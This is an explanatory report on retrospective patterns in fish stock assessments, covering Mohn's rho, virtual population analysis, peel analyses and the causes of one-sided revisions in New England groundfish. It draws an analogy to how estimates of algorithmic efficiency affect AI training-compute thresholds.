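# Retrospective patterns in fish stock assessments and one-sided revision in AI compute thresholds

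## How catch limits and AI compute thresholds rest on estimates

A stock assessment is a statistical model that estimates past and present numbers in a fish population from catches, surveys and the ages of sampled fish. Governments use assessments to set catch limits. In many assessments, the estimate for a given year shifts repeatedly in the same direction as later data come in. For example, the estimate of the 2015 stock might fall with each annual update. Fisheries scientists call this a retrospective pattern and measure it with a statistic called Mohn's rho. When the shift is downward, the later data imply that the first estimate and the catch limit based on it were too high.

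AI regulation may have a similar weakness. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so a regulator who wants to keep the threshold current has to estimate that improvement. If later studies keep revising the estimate in the same direction, thresholds based on it will be consistently too high or consistently too low.

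### What an assessment estimates

Scientists have to estimate the size of a fish stock because nearly all of the fish are out of sight. NOAA Fisheries, also known as the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), manages fishing in US federal waters. Its *Understanding Population Assessments* defines a stock as a group of one species that lives in one area and mixes enough to breed. *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), from the agency's parent body, NOAA, describes three kinds of input to an assessment: abundance, mostly from research surveys; biology, such as growth and reproduction; and catch, which NOAA Fisheries tracks through dockside monitors, observers at sea and logbooks. The agency manages more than 500 stocks and completes about 200 assessments a year, so the assessment behind a catch limit can be some years old.

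The model's central quantities are fishing mortality (F), the rate at which fish die from fishing, and natural mortality (M), the rate at which they die from everything else. If both rates stay constant through a year, N fish at the start become N·e^−(F+M) at the end. With M at 0.2, 82% of the fish survive a year with no fishing, and 55% survive a year with F at 0.4. *The Population Model*, a chapter in a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), points out that the catch is the only part of these deaths that anyone observes. Assessors therefore usually assume a value for M and often hold it constant from year to year.

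Recruitment is the number of young fish that join the stock each year. Spawning stock biomass (SSB), the total weight of the mature fish, is the main measure managers use to judge a stock's health. Catchability is the factor that links a survey's catch to the true size of the stock. A research trawl that takes one fish in every 100,000 has a catchability of 0.00001. Nobody knows the catchability beforehand, so the model has to estimate it along with the stock.

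The terminal year is the last year of data in an assessment. Its estimate is the least certain in the series, but it matters most for the next catch limit because projections start from it. That limit can apply years after the terminal year. Headwaters Wire's *US fisheries service finds four Atlantic cod stocks overfished* (November 2026) reported that NMFS had found the spawning stock biomass of four cod stocks off New England to be below the legal minimum. Those findings came from assessments completed in 2024 with data through 2023. The catch limits for the same stocks, which NMFS set through Amendment 25, cover a fishing year that ends on 30 April 2027.

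Assessors choose among several families of model. Virtual population analysis (VPA) treats recorded catches as exact and adds them up backwards for each cohort (the fish born in one year) to calculate how many fish must have been alive. A statistical catch-at-age model allows for errors in the recorded catch and searches for the stock history whose predicted catches and survey results best fit the records. A state-space model also lets the stock depart at random from the survival equation each year, and estimates the size of those departures separately from measurement error. The four cod assessments used a state-space model, the Woods Hole Assessment Model.

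### Working backwards from a guess

VPA is the easiest of these to follow by hand, and it shows why the distant past firms up while the terminal year stays weak. The exact equation that links catch to numbers has no direct solution, so a computer must approach it by repeated trial. Pope (1971), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of Virtual Population Analysis*, offered a shortcut that amounts to supposing that the whole year's catch comes out of the water at midyear. N(t) fish then undergo half a year of natural deaths, lose C(t) to the nets, and undergo another half year of natural deaths. Running those steps in reverse gives

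N(t) = N(t+1)·e^M + C(t)·e^(M/2)

For a cohort of Arctic cod born in 1956, Pope's numbers came within about 2% of those from the full equation.

The formula works back one year at a time from the number of fish still alive at the end of the terminal year. The assessor has to guess that number, because the catch records don't include fish that nobody has caught yet. Suppose that M is 0.2, that the fleet took 500 fish from the cohort in the terminal year and 1,000 the year before, and that the assessor guesses first 1,000 survivors and then 2,000. The multipliers are e^0.2 = 1.221 for the survivors and e^0.1 = 1.105 for the catch. On the lower guess, the cohort began the terminal year with 1,000 × 1.221 + 500 × 1.105 = 1,774 fish. Repeating the step gives the number for the year before, and the same calculation gives both years' numbers for the higher guess.

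| Point in time | Catch in the following year | Fish alive, if 1,000 survived | Fish alive, if 2,000 survived | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the terminal year | not yet known | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| Start of the terminal year | 500 | 1,774 | 2,995 | 1.69 |
| Start of the year before | 1,000 | 3,272 | 4,764 | 1.46 |

The gap between the two columns widens from 1,000 to 1,492 fish but shrinks as a proportion. Each step back adds the same known catch to both columns, so the guess becomes a smaller share of the total. According to Pope, going back one year multiplies the relative error by e^−F, where F is the true fishing mortality in that year. If 1,000 is the right number in the example, the guess of 2,000 makes the estimates 100% too high at the end of the terminal year, 69% too high at its start and 46% too high a year earlier.

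Heavy fishing therefore makes estimates of a stock's past more accurate. Pope's calculations start from a guess at the last year's fishing mortality (F), which is equivalent to a guess at the number of survivors because a low F implies many of them. Once the fishing mortalities of the earlier years add up to 2.0, guessing half the true F makes the early estimate at most 14% too high, and guessing double the true F makes it at most 7% too low. The Arctic cod reached that sum within two years, counting back from the oldest age. In a lightly fished stock, the guess affects estimates further back in time. In an FAO example where fishing causes a fifth of all deaths in a cohort, the fish assumed to be alive at age 12 still account for 22% of the estimated recruitment.

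For the terminal year, there are no later catches to reduce the error. Assessors instead use surveys, choosing the number of survivors that best fits the survey catches and the estimated catchability. The estimate for last year therefore relies largely on a sample and a conversion factor, while the estimate for ten years ago relies largely on recorded catches. Newer families of models use different statistical methods, but they are limited by the same lack of information about the cohorts now in the water.

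This convergence explains why estimates for a given year change as data accumulate, but not whether they rise or fall. If assessors guessed too high about as often as too low, later revisions would scatter around zero, and a manager could treat them as noise.

### From an estimate to a catch limit

A harvest control rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that turns an estimate of stock size into a catch limit. The rule for groundfish (cod, haddock, flounders and other fish that live near the bottom) off New England starts from F_MSY, the fishing mortality that would give the largest catch a stock can sustain year after year. Scientists can seldom estimate F_MSY directly, so for most of these stocks they use a proxy called F40%, the fishing mortality at which an average recruit contributes 40% of the spawning biomass it would in an unfished stock. Applying F40% to the estimated stock gives the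 overfishing limit, and applying 75% of F40% gives the acceptable biological catch, which caps the annual limit.

*Demonstration of the New England Fishery Management Council's New Risk Policy* (Kerr, Brothers and Schneider) sets out the rule's four levels. Level A, the default, is the 75% figure. Level B lowers F further where an overfished stock would otherwise miss its rebuilding deadline. Level C allows only incidental catch of stocks that could not rebuild in time even without fishing. Level D leaves stocks of unknown status to case-by-case advice. As of September 2025, 14 of the 22 groundfish stocks came under level A, all but one of them at 75%. The 14 included the four cod stocks, although their assessments already put them in the overfished range. They came under level A because the council had only just redrawn the boundaries between cod stocks and had no rebuilding plan for the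 new ones.

NMFS's March 2026 proposed rule, *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions*, put the 2026 overfishing limit for western Gulf of Maine cod, the largest of the four, at 603 tonnes and the acceptable catch at 460. Both figures scale with the estimate of how many fish there are. If that estimate were 31% too high, the true overfishing limit would be 460 tonnes, leaving no safety margin. With any larger overestimate, a fleet that took the full acceptable catch would be overfishing.

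Errors of that kind have had large effects in New England. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, compared the targets managers had set since 2004 with what happened. Catches averaged 29% below the target, but the share of the stock that the fleet removed was 151% above the target rate. Boats could stay under the limits and still take too much because managers had set the limits for more fish than there were. Several kinds of scientific error contributed to the excess, and the largest was overestimated abundance.

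The council for the mid-Atlantic states uses a method called P*, which sets catch limits further below the overfishing limit when an assessment is less certain. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute (GMRI 2021) tested P* for New England groundfish alongside three alternatives: a ramp that lowers F gradually once SSB falls below half its target, a single step from 75% to 70% of F_MSY, and a ramp that also bars the advised catch from changing by more than 20% in a year. New England's present margin depends only on the status of the stock, as Kerr and colleagues note. A stock whose last five assessments were all too high therefore gets the same 25% reduction in F as one whose assessments have held steady, unless someone corrects the estimate before it enters the formula. The New England council has begun to rewrite the rule, partly to account for growing uncertainty in the assessments, and that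 work was still on an agenda in August 2026 (NEFMC 2026).

### Compute thresholds and the reversed sign

An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, which its developer can count. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or prohibition applies. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is harder to establish in advance.

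Training compute becomes a less accurate stand-in for capability as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that a given capability takes less compute to train. The gain is expressed as a yearly factor and includes improvements in data as well as algorithms. At 3× per year, a capability that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 the year after. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year, so if the reference is the start of those two years, 10^24 FLOP at the end counts as 9 × 10^24. The real factor is very uncertain. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects estimates from about 1.1× to 300× per year, and its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

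A regulator can obtain the FLOP count of a training run, much as a port can weigh landings, but it has to infer how much capability each FLOP yields, as a fishery has to infer the size of its stock. A catch limit is too loose when the assessment overestimates biomass, whereas a compute threshold is too loose when the regulator underestimates efficiency gains. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, but the regulator believes it doubled and halves the threshold. Developers can then reach the capability the regulator had in mind with a third of the old compute, so their models fall below the new threshold. The opposite errors make the limits too strict. Underestimating biomass keeps boats in port unnecessarily, and overestimating efficiency gains subjects weaker models to rules not meant for them.

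## Measuring the pattern with Mohn's rho

Scientists use a retrospective analysis to check whether revisions to an assessment run in one direction. They first fit the model to the whole data series, which gives the full model. Then they delete the last year of catches, survey results and ages, fit the same model again, and repeat, deleting one more year each time. Each shortened rerun is a peel. A peel that stops in 2020 gives the estimate for 2020 that today's model would have produced without any later data. The full model's estimate for 2020 also uses the catches and surveys since then, so the difference between the two estimates is the effect of the later data.

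The usual summary of these gaps comes from a 1999 paper by R. Mohn, *The retrospective problem in sequential population analysis*, which examined a cod fishery and simulated data. Sequential population analysis is another name for VPA and its relatives. Mohn defined the problem as "a systematic inconsistency among a series of estimates" made from longer and longer runs of data, in the wording that Legault (2009), in *Report of the Retrospective Working Group*, quotes. The statistic that now carries Mohn's name is the average relative difference between the peels and the full model. Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, write it in a form equivalent to

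ρ = (1/n) · Σ [X(y|y) − X(y|Y)] / X(y|Y)

Here Y is the terminal year of the full model, n is the number of peels, and the sum runs from y = Y − n to Y − 1. X is the quantity of interest, such as SSB. X(y|y) is the estimate for year y from the peel that ends in y, and X(y|Y) is the full model's estimate for year y.

Suppose that an assessment has data through 2025 and that its scientists run five peels.

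| Last year of data in the peel | Peel's SSB for that year (tonnes) | Full model's SSB for that year (tonnes) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 2023 | 16,500 | 12,500 | 0.32 |
| 2022 | 14,300 | 13,000 | 0.10 |
| 2021 | 17,500 | 14,000 | 0.25 |
| 2020 | 16,950 | 15,000 | 0.13 |

The differences add up to 1.00, and dividing by five gives ρ = 0.20. On average, the model's terminal-year estimates have been 20% higher than its current estimates for the same years. Managers need the 2025 estimate, which is missing from the table because there are no later data to compare it with. If the pattern continues, it will also be about 20% higher than later estimates for 2025, which is why some regulators divide it by 1 + ρ.

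Mohn's original formula, as Legault gives it, adds up the relative differences without dividing by their number. It would give 1.00 for this stock, and seven peels with the same average difference would give 1.40. Anyone comparing older and newer values of ρ therefore has to check which form the scientists used. Legault's working group, which met in 2008 at the US Northeast Fisheries Science Center in Woods Hole, also tried a version that compares every year in each peel rather than only the last. A 25-year assessment then requires 300 comparisons instead of the seven in the group's example of Mohn's statistic. The group found no important difference between the two versions in any of its analyses.

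Because ρ is an average, positive and negative differences cancel. If the second and fourth differences in the table were negative, ρ would be about −0.03, and a scientist would call the revisions noise. Cancellation can also hide a real pattern. According to Legault, the patterns for Georges Bank cod and summer flounder suddenly changed direction, and peels from both sides of such a change would partly offset each other. One bad peel can also make the revisions look consistent when they aren't, since four perfect peels and one that is 100% too high also give ρ = 0.20.

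For these reasons, scientists usually also look at a plot with one line for the full model and a shorter line for each peel. In a strong pattern, the ends of the short lines all lie on the same side of the long one. But when a stock has risen or fallen steeply in recent years, scientists can misjudge from the plot whether there is a pattern. Legault's example is Georges Bank haddock, for which the report shows a second plot of percentage differences beside the usual one.

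### Positive and negative values

A positive ρ for SSB means that the first estimates were higher than the later ones. The ρ for fishing mortality (F) usually has the opposite sign. The recorded catch doesn't change with the stock estimate, so a model that overestimates the stock underestimates the rate of fishing that produced the catch. If SSB in a peel is 20% too high, F will be roughly 17% too low, because 1/1.20 is 0.83.

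The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* treats a positive ρ for biomass and a negative ρ for F as the direction that calls for concern. Its two examples are Species A, a long-lived fish with a ρ of 0.203 for SSB and −0.12 for F, and Species B, a short-lived one with 0.22 and −0.19. In both cases the assessment appears to overestimate the stock and underestimate fishing mortality, so catch limits based on it would be too high.

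When the catch for the terminal year isn't in yet, the estimate of F for that year is very uncertain, so scientists sometimes compare estimates for the year before. The working groups for Northeast Arctic cod and haddock do this. They belong to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic.

### How large is too large

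ICES's *Call for participants to workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments (WKFORBIAS)* (2019) reports that revisions for a number of ICES stocks keep going in the same direction, when scientists would expect them to vary randomly. A consistent direction is hard to distinguish from random variation with only a handful of peels. As late as 2009, Legault could give no rule of thumb for how large ρ had to be to indicate a pattern, and scientists mostly judged by eye, counting the years that deviated in the same direction.

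The rule that many now use comes from *Looking in the rear-view mirror*, a simulation study by Hurtado-Ferro, Szuwalski and colleagues (2015). In a simulation, scientists invent the true history of a stock, so they know what the assessment should find. *ss3sim* (Anderson, Monnahan and colleagues, 2013) describes a software package that five members of the team had earlier written for such simulations. An operating model generates the true population. The software samples catches and surveys from it with random error, fits a second model to those data, and compares the two models over many repetitions. The package came with three life histories, based on North Sea cod, yellowtail flounder and Pacific sardine, and could add a retrospective analysis to any run.

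Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues ran simulations that varied the history of fishing and let natural mortality, growth or selectivity (how strongly the fishery catches each size or age of fish) change over time. Some of the assessment models allowed for those changes, and others wrongly held the changing quantity constant. Models with the wrong assumption tended to produce larger values of ρ. But ρ also departed from zero when the model was correct, and its size and sign differed among life histories.

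They therefore proposed a range for each type of fish. For long-lived species, a ρ below −0.15 or above 0.20 counts as a retrospective pattern. For short-lived species, the bounds are −0.22 and 0.30. The Atlantic States commission separates the two groups at a maximum age of 15 years, though its scientists may classify a fish differently based on its growth and mortality. The bounds of each range are nearly symmetric as ratios. An estimate 20% too high is off by about the same factor as one 17% too low, and 30% too high corresponds to 23% too low.

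Much of the appeal of fixed bounds is that they are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they still leave room for judgement near the limits. In its worked example, the commission counts Species A's ρ of 0.203 as inside the bounds, although the limit is 0.20.

### Testing ρ against chance

A single pair of bounds can't suit every stock, because how much ρ varies by chance depends on the data. In one demonstration with a cod-like stock, Anderson and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the survey error from 0.1 to 0.4, and the errors in recent estimates of SSB grew. Each peel ends with such estimates, so a stock with a poor survey is likely to have larger values of ρ even if its model is right.

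Runs in one direction are also more common than one might expect. If five peels were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the full model, all five would fall on the same side one time in 16. They aren't independent, because neighbouring peels share nearly all their data and all five are compared with the same full model. In a thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, Rajakaruna (2003) simulated realistic random errors in the inputs to a VPA and found that one-directional patterns were highly likely to arise by chance.

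Legault's working group concluded instead that a lasting change in the fishery, the fish or the survey was more likely than random noise to cause strong patterns. It simulated a population like summer flounder, with random errors as large as those estimated for the real catch and survey data. The simulations produced only minor patterns compared with the strong one in the actual assessment, and adding more noise did not produce any strong ones. The two findings are compatible if chance often pushes the peels to one side but seldom pushes them far, in which case the size of ρ is better evidence than the run of signs.

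A scientist therefore needs a margin of error for the particular ρ they have calculated. Miller and Legault (2017), in *Statistical behavior of retrospective patterns*, obtained one with a parametric bootstrap. The method uses the fitted model and its assumed errors to generate many artificial sets of observations, then repeats the retrospective analysis on each. The spread of the resulting ρ values gives a variance and a confidence interval. Miller and Legault tested the method on a simulated stock resembling Georges Bank yellowtail flounder in which natural mortality changed. The intervals contained the right value about as often as they should, particularly at confidence levels near 95%.

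Breivik and colleagues turned the idea into a significance test for state-space models. Their question is whether the most recent years of data are consistent with the model that scientists would have fitted before those years. The test takes five steps:

1. Fit the model to the data up to the start of the retrospective period, five years before the terminal year.
2. Draw a possible state of the stock at that point, within the uncertainty of the fit.
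3. Project the stock forward to the terminal year, with random variation in recruitment, survival and fishing.
4. Generate the catches and survey results that such a stock would yield, with measurement error.
5. Refit the model to the old data plus the artificial data, run the peels and calculate ρ.

Breivik and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 5 a thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form an acceptance interval, and a real ρ outside it counts as significant.

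They applied the test to two Norwegian stocks with very different records. For Northeast Arctic cod, catches at age go back to 1946 and the model uses four surveys. For coastal cod north of 67°N, the catch data begin in 1994 and the model uses two surveys. The acceptance interval for SSB was narrower than the standard −0.15 to 0.20 for the Arctic stock and wider for the coastal one, so the standard bounds would miss some patterns where the data are good and raise false alarms where they are poor.

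Neither cod assessment failed. The P value is the probability of a ρ at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is right. The usual cut-off is 0.05.

| Quantity | P value, Northeast Arctic cod | P value, coastal cod |
|---|---|---|
| SSB | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Fishing mortality | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Recruitment | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The test can add to what a plot shows, as it did for an earlier version of the Arctic model. That version included a correlation between the fishing mortalities of neighbouring ages, which ICES scientists had dropped because the plot for F showed a retrospective pattern. Breivik and colleagues put the correlation back and ran the test. The revision looked clearly one-sided, with the full model's estimates of F lower than the peels' in every year they compared, but the P value was 0.1, and they considered the pattern only a weak sign that something was wrong with the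 model.

Miller and Legault's bootstrap generated new observations for the whole period. Breivik and colleagues also generated new histories of the stock for the last five years, because the flexibility of state-space models can mask some errors. If natural mortality has tripled unnoticed, for example, such a model can fit the missing fish as a run of unusually poor survival. Artificial data based on that fit would contain the same run, so the retrospective pattern would look normal. Starting the simulation from the older data avoids this, but only for errors that began within the last five years. Earlier errors already partly affect the model used to generate the comparison.

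To see which errors the test could detect, the team introduced errors into simulated data. When natural mortality rose over five years to three times the value in the model, ρ for SSB was significant in about 88% of runs for Arctic cod and 97% for coastal cod. The test was less reliable for survey catchability and misreported catches, often missing even a tripling of catchability or boats reporting a third of what they caught. Changing the amount of random scatter, rather than its average, did not change the median ρ. A significant ρ is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but a non-significant ρ is weak evidence that there is none.

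### Five peels or seven

ICES normally uses five peels and the Northeast Fisheries Science Center uses seven. The software documented in Magnusson's *Calculate Mohn's rho, the average relative bias of retrospective estimates* defaults to five, following ICES guidelines from 2018. The Atlantic States commission lets the scientists on each assessment choose the number, and cites Miller and Legault's finding that ρ often stabilizes after five peels.

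Two extra peels can still change the verdict on a stock near the bounds. In the example with ρ = 0.20, suppose the peels ending in 2019 and 2018 had differences of 0.02 and 0.05. The average over seven peels would be 0.15, well within the range for a long-lived fish. If the differences were 0.40 and 0.33, the average would be 0.25, well outside the range.

Averaging over more peels reduces the noise in ρ, but it also dilutes a pattern that began recently and leaves less data for the earliest peel. Stocks with short records have the noisiest ρ and the fewest years to spare for extra peels. One of the two coastal cod surveys has results from 2003 to 2020, so five peels would leave 13 years of it and seven would leave 11.

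Agencies differ on several conventions, including the number of peels. The ICES and Northeast Center guidelines had led to opposite advice on whether to adjust some of the commission's recent assessments, so the commission set up a working group on retrospective patterns, which met in summer 2023.

### When the full model is wrong

Magnusson's documentation calls each difference between a peel and the full model a "relative bias". The name fits only if the full model is right, which nobody can check for a real stock. The full model is the run with the most data. When another year of data arrives, today's full model becomes a peel, and its estimates can be revised too.

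A model can therefore have a ρ of zero and still be badly wrong. Suppose the true natural mortality rate has always been 0.3 and the assessors have always assumed 0.2. Every peel contains the same mistake, so the estimates are all too high or all too low by a similar proportion. The peels then agree with the full model, and no pattern appears. Legault explains that a pattern appears only if something the model treats as fixed changes over time.

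Peels can also easily agree for bad reasons. In *Validation of Alternative Stock Assessment Hypotheses*, a study of shortfin mako sharks, Kell points out that one can remove a retrospective pattern by ignoring the data. If a model gives almost no weight to the latest survey, adding that survey will hardly change its estimates. Kell instead used hindcasting, which tests how well a model predicts observations that the analyst has held back, whereas ρ compares the model only with its own earlier runs.

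Legault's working group showed that a retrospective pattern can disappear without the estimates becoming more accurate. It created patterns in simulated stocks from three causes: missing catch, a change in natural mortality and a change in survey catchability. It then adjusted the inputs for each of the three in turn, regardless of the true cause. The pattern disappeared in all nine combinations, but none of the new estimates was closer to the truth. Breivik and colleagues cite similar simulations, published by Szuwalski and others in 2018, in which some changes to a model reduced ρ but increased the error in the reference points that managers use as targets and limits.

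Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues used simulations, where the true biomass was known, to compare ρ with the bias in terminal-year biomass. They found no relation between ρ and either the size or the direction of that bias. A ρ of 0.20 is good reason to suspect that the model has missed a change, but it doesn't establish that the current estimate is 20% too high, or even that it's too high, because later data can move an estimate away from the truth as well as towards it.

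### Peels and published assessments

A peel from 2020 can differ from the assessment published in 2020, because scientists may since have corrected old catch records, added a survey, changed an assumption or replaced the model. Legault calls the comparison of peels "within-model" and the comparison of successive published assessments "historical". In this report, a within-model comparison reveals a retrospective pattern, and a historical comparison reveals a revision across assessments.

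A peel and the assessment published at the time can give different estimates for the same stock and year. In the worked example, the peel put SSB in 2020 at 16,950 tonnes and the full model put it at 15,000. Suppose the assessment published at the time had put it at 18,000, which is 20% above the full model's estimate. The drop from 18,000 to 16,950 comes from changes to the model or to older data. The drop from 16,950 to 15,000 comes from later data, and only this drop enters ρ.

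Scientists use peels to diagnose a model because only the number of years varies between runs. Managers have more reason to care about the published series, since they set catch limits from it. A better model can remove the pattern from the peels but not from the series already published. ICES reviewed its assessment of Northeast Arctic cod and found a clear retrospective pattern in SSB. One of the surveys had expanded its area some years before, so the scientists gave it separate catchabilities before and after the expansion, and the pattern went away. Peels of the new model agree with one another, but managers had already set earlier catch limits using the old one.

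The same distinction applies to estimates of AI training efficiency. Peels require a single model that someone can rerun on older data. A series of published estimates, each with its own data and method, can show only revision across assessments. Any drift might come from the methods rather than from new evidence.

The Atlantic States commission checks both kinds of revision. For Species A, all five peels for SSB and F fell within the full model's confidence intervals, but the previous published assessment's SSB estimate for 2017 was just outside the update's 95% interval for that year. For Species B, the previous assessment's terminal-year estimates of F and egg production were within the update's intervals. However, that assessment had ended with two years of unusually high recruitment, which the update revised downward, and the update itself ended with another two such years. The fishery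 takes mainly fish aged two to four, so catch limits for the next three years depend heavily on those recent recruitment estimates, whatever the value of ρ.

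## Why an assessment keeps revising in one direction

An assessment model has to treat some things as constant. It usually assumes that every year a survey catches the same share of the stock, natural causes kill fish at the same rate, and the catch records are equally complete. If one of these changes and the model still holds it constant, no single stock history fits both the old data and the new. Each year then adds more data from the new conditions, and the estimates for earlier years shift again in the same direction.

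### A survey whose catchability doubles

Suppose a survey index of 100 has always meant 1,000 tonnes of fish. The survey's catchability then doubles without anyone noticing, perhaps because the fish have moved into the area it covers. At the start of 2021 there are 1,000 tonnes in the sea, but the index is 200 and the model's estimate is 2,000 tonnes. Managers want the fleet to take a quarter of the stock each year, so they set the catch limit at 500 tonnes, which is half of the actual stock.

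For simplicity, this example follows one group of fish and ignores growth, natural deaths and new recruits. The fleet catches its full limit of 500 tonnes. A year later 500 tonnes are left, the index is 100 and the model's estimate is 1,000 tonnes. Adding back the catch lowers the estimate of the 2021 stock from 2,000 tonnes to 1,500. The same steps repeat each year.

| Start of year | Survey index | Estimated stock that year (tonnes) | Total catch since the start of 2021 (tonnes) | Revised estimate for 2021 (tonnes) | Estimated share of the stock caught in 2021 |
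|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 25% (planned) |
| 2022 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 2023 | 50 | 500 | 750 | 1,250 | 40% |
| 2024 | 25 | 250 | 875 | 1,125 | 44% |
| 2025 | 12.5 | 125 | 938 | 1,063 | 47% |

The estimate for 2021 falls towards the true 1,000 tonnes, and the estimated share caught rises towards the true 50%, as recorded catches replace the inflated survey figure. But this corrects only past years. Each new terminal-year estimate depends on the latest survey, so it is again twice the true value, and the next catch limit is again twice what managers intended. In simulations that Legault's working group reviewed, a lasting change in catchability kept producing the pattern no matter how many years of data accumulated under the new value.

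Mohn's rho for this stock, calculated in 2025 from four peels, would be 0.65, although the latest estimate is 100% too high. The statistic understates the error because the full model's estimates for recent years are still too high.

A real model would react more slowly because it would estimate one catchability from the whole survey series. Twenty years of older surveys would keep the first stock estimate well below 2,000 tonnes, and the estimated catchability would then rise gradually with each new year of data. Legault describes a steady drift in catchability across successive peels as typical of assessments with a retrospective pattern. If the true catchability had halved, the first stock estimates would be too low and later data would raise them.

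### Other causes of the same revisions

In February 2008, a panel reviewed the models for 19 New England groundfish stocks. Its report, *Panel Summary Report of the Groundfish Assessment Review Meeting (GARM III)* (O'Boyle, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2008), lists four possible causes of a retrospective pattern: changes in unrecorded catch, natural mortality, survey catchability and fishery selectivity.

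Unrecorded catch could explain every number in the table above. Suppose the survey never changed and there really were 2,000 tonnes of fish at the start of 2021. Suppose also that the fleet reported its full catch in earlier years, but this time took 1,000 tonnes and reported only 500. That would leave 1,000 tonnes in the water, with a survey index of 100 and a recorded catch of 500 tonnes. Higher natural mortality could explain the numbers equally well, if the fleet took only the 500 tonnes it reported and predators or disease killed another 500 that the model doesn't allow for.

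| What changed | True stock, start of 2021 (tonnes) | True stock, start of 2025 (tonnes) | Share the fleet takes each year | Error in the 2025 estimate of 125 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey catchability doubled | 1,000 | 63 | 50% | 100% too high |
| Half of the catch goes unreported | 2,000 | 125 | 50% | None |
| Natural deaths rose to equal the catch | 2,000 | 125 | 25% | None |

Under all three explanations, ρ is 0.65 and the estimate for 2021 falls from 2,000 tonnes to 1,063. If catchability doubled, the revisions bring the estimate closer to the truth, and managers would need to halve the catch limit. If the cause was unreported catch or natural mortality, the first estimate was right and the revisions make the estimate less accurate. Managers would need to police the landings if catch went unreported. If natural deaths rose, the fleet is already taking the quarter of the stock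 that managers intended, and managers have to decide whether the stock can sustain that.

Legault's group produced these patterns in simulations with a full age-structured model. In separate runs, the group removed 60% of the catch from the records from 1990 onwards, raised natural mortality from 0.2 to 0.4, and doubled survey catchability. Each change made estimates of SSB fall and estimates of fishing mortality rise as years were added, which is the most common pattern in real assessments. When the early catch records were incomplete and the recent ones were good, the revisions went the other way.

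For natural mortality, the direction of the revisions depended only on whether the true rate had risen or fallen. The rate assumed in the model determined which years were wrong. Estimates for the early years were accurate if the model used the old rate, but not if it used the new one. Since nobody knows the true rate for a real stock, assessors can't use the direction of a pattern to decide which part of the series to trust.

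A change in selectivity can bias a stock estimate by changing the ages of the fish in the catch. Suppose boats begin to catch younger fish. In a model with constant selectivity, the extra young fish look like an unusually large year class, so the stock estimate rises. It falls again as those fish grow older and yield only ordinary catches.

Closing part of the fishing grounds can have a similar effect on animals that stay in one place. In Legault's simulations, the population grew quickly inside the closed area, where the survey counted it but the fleet couldn't catch it. Letting the animals move between areas weakened or removed the pattern. O'Boyle and colleagues thought closures were unlikely to matter much for groundfish.

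The revisions stay one-sided if the change is permanent. This pattern is usually stronger and easier to see through the noise in the data than the pattern from a disturbance of a year or two, which pushes the estimates one way and then the other.

### Why the cause is so hard to find

Assessors can often see that their data conflict before they run a model. For yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, the catch divided by the survey's measure of biomass fell steeply after 1994, which suggests much lighter fishing. If natural mortality stayed constant, the total death rate should have dropped too, but the rate estimated from the surveys hardly changed. Unreported catch, more natural deaths, or a survey that had begun to catch a larger share of the stock could each explain the mismatch.

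The yellowtail assessors split the survey series in two and let the model estimate a separate catchability for each part. The retrospective pattern largely disappeared, but catchability rose three- to fivefold at the break, and nothing about the surveys could explain the increase. Legault's group concluded that the higher catchability stood in for some unknown mechanism. The scientists who split a survey for Northeast Arctic cod had a better reason, because they knew that the survey area had expanded.

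Other explanations for the strong patterns in the northeastern US also need implausibly large changes. *Data-rich but model-resistant* (Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that missing catch would have to be three to five times the reported catch, or natural mortality would have to rise from 0.2 to nearly 1.0. Without fishing, 82% of the fish would survive a year at 0.2, but only 37% would at 1.0. Review panels haven't found changes of that size believable. Several smaller changes may be acting together. For Gulf of Maine cod, *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) shows that assuming missing catch, higher natural mortality, or smaller amounts of both could largely remove the pattern.

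Legault's group looked for a diagnostic that would identify the cause and found none, even in simulated data with little noise. One method made small changes to the catches, natural mortality and catchabilities in turn to measure how much each affected ρ. It pointed to catchability every time, whatever the true cause. Another method fitted the model to a moving window of years to detect a jump in the estimated catchability. The jump could show roughly when something had changed, but not what, and was hard to see in noisy data.

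A good fit also doesn't show that assessors have found the right cause. When the catch records or natural mortality had changed in a simulated stock, splitting the surveys in the exact year of the change produced a model that fitted the data well but still misestimated the stock. With a real stock, assessors would have had no obvious reason to reject that model.

In *Reducing retrospective patterns in stock assessment and impacts on management performance* (2018), Szuwalski and colleagues examined how such errors affect the advice managers receive. They simulated stocks in which natural mortality, selectivity or growth changed over time, then fitted assessments that allowed one of these processes to vary. This generally shrank the retrospective pattern, even when the assessment varied the wrong process. But varying the wrong process sometimes produced drastically mistaken advice, which led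 to overfishing in some cases and needlessly small catches in others. Legault's *Rose vs. Rho* (2020) likewise found that models which all remove the pattern can give widely different histories of the same stock.

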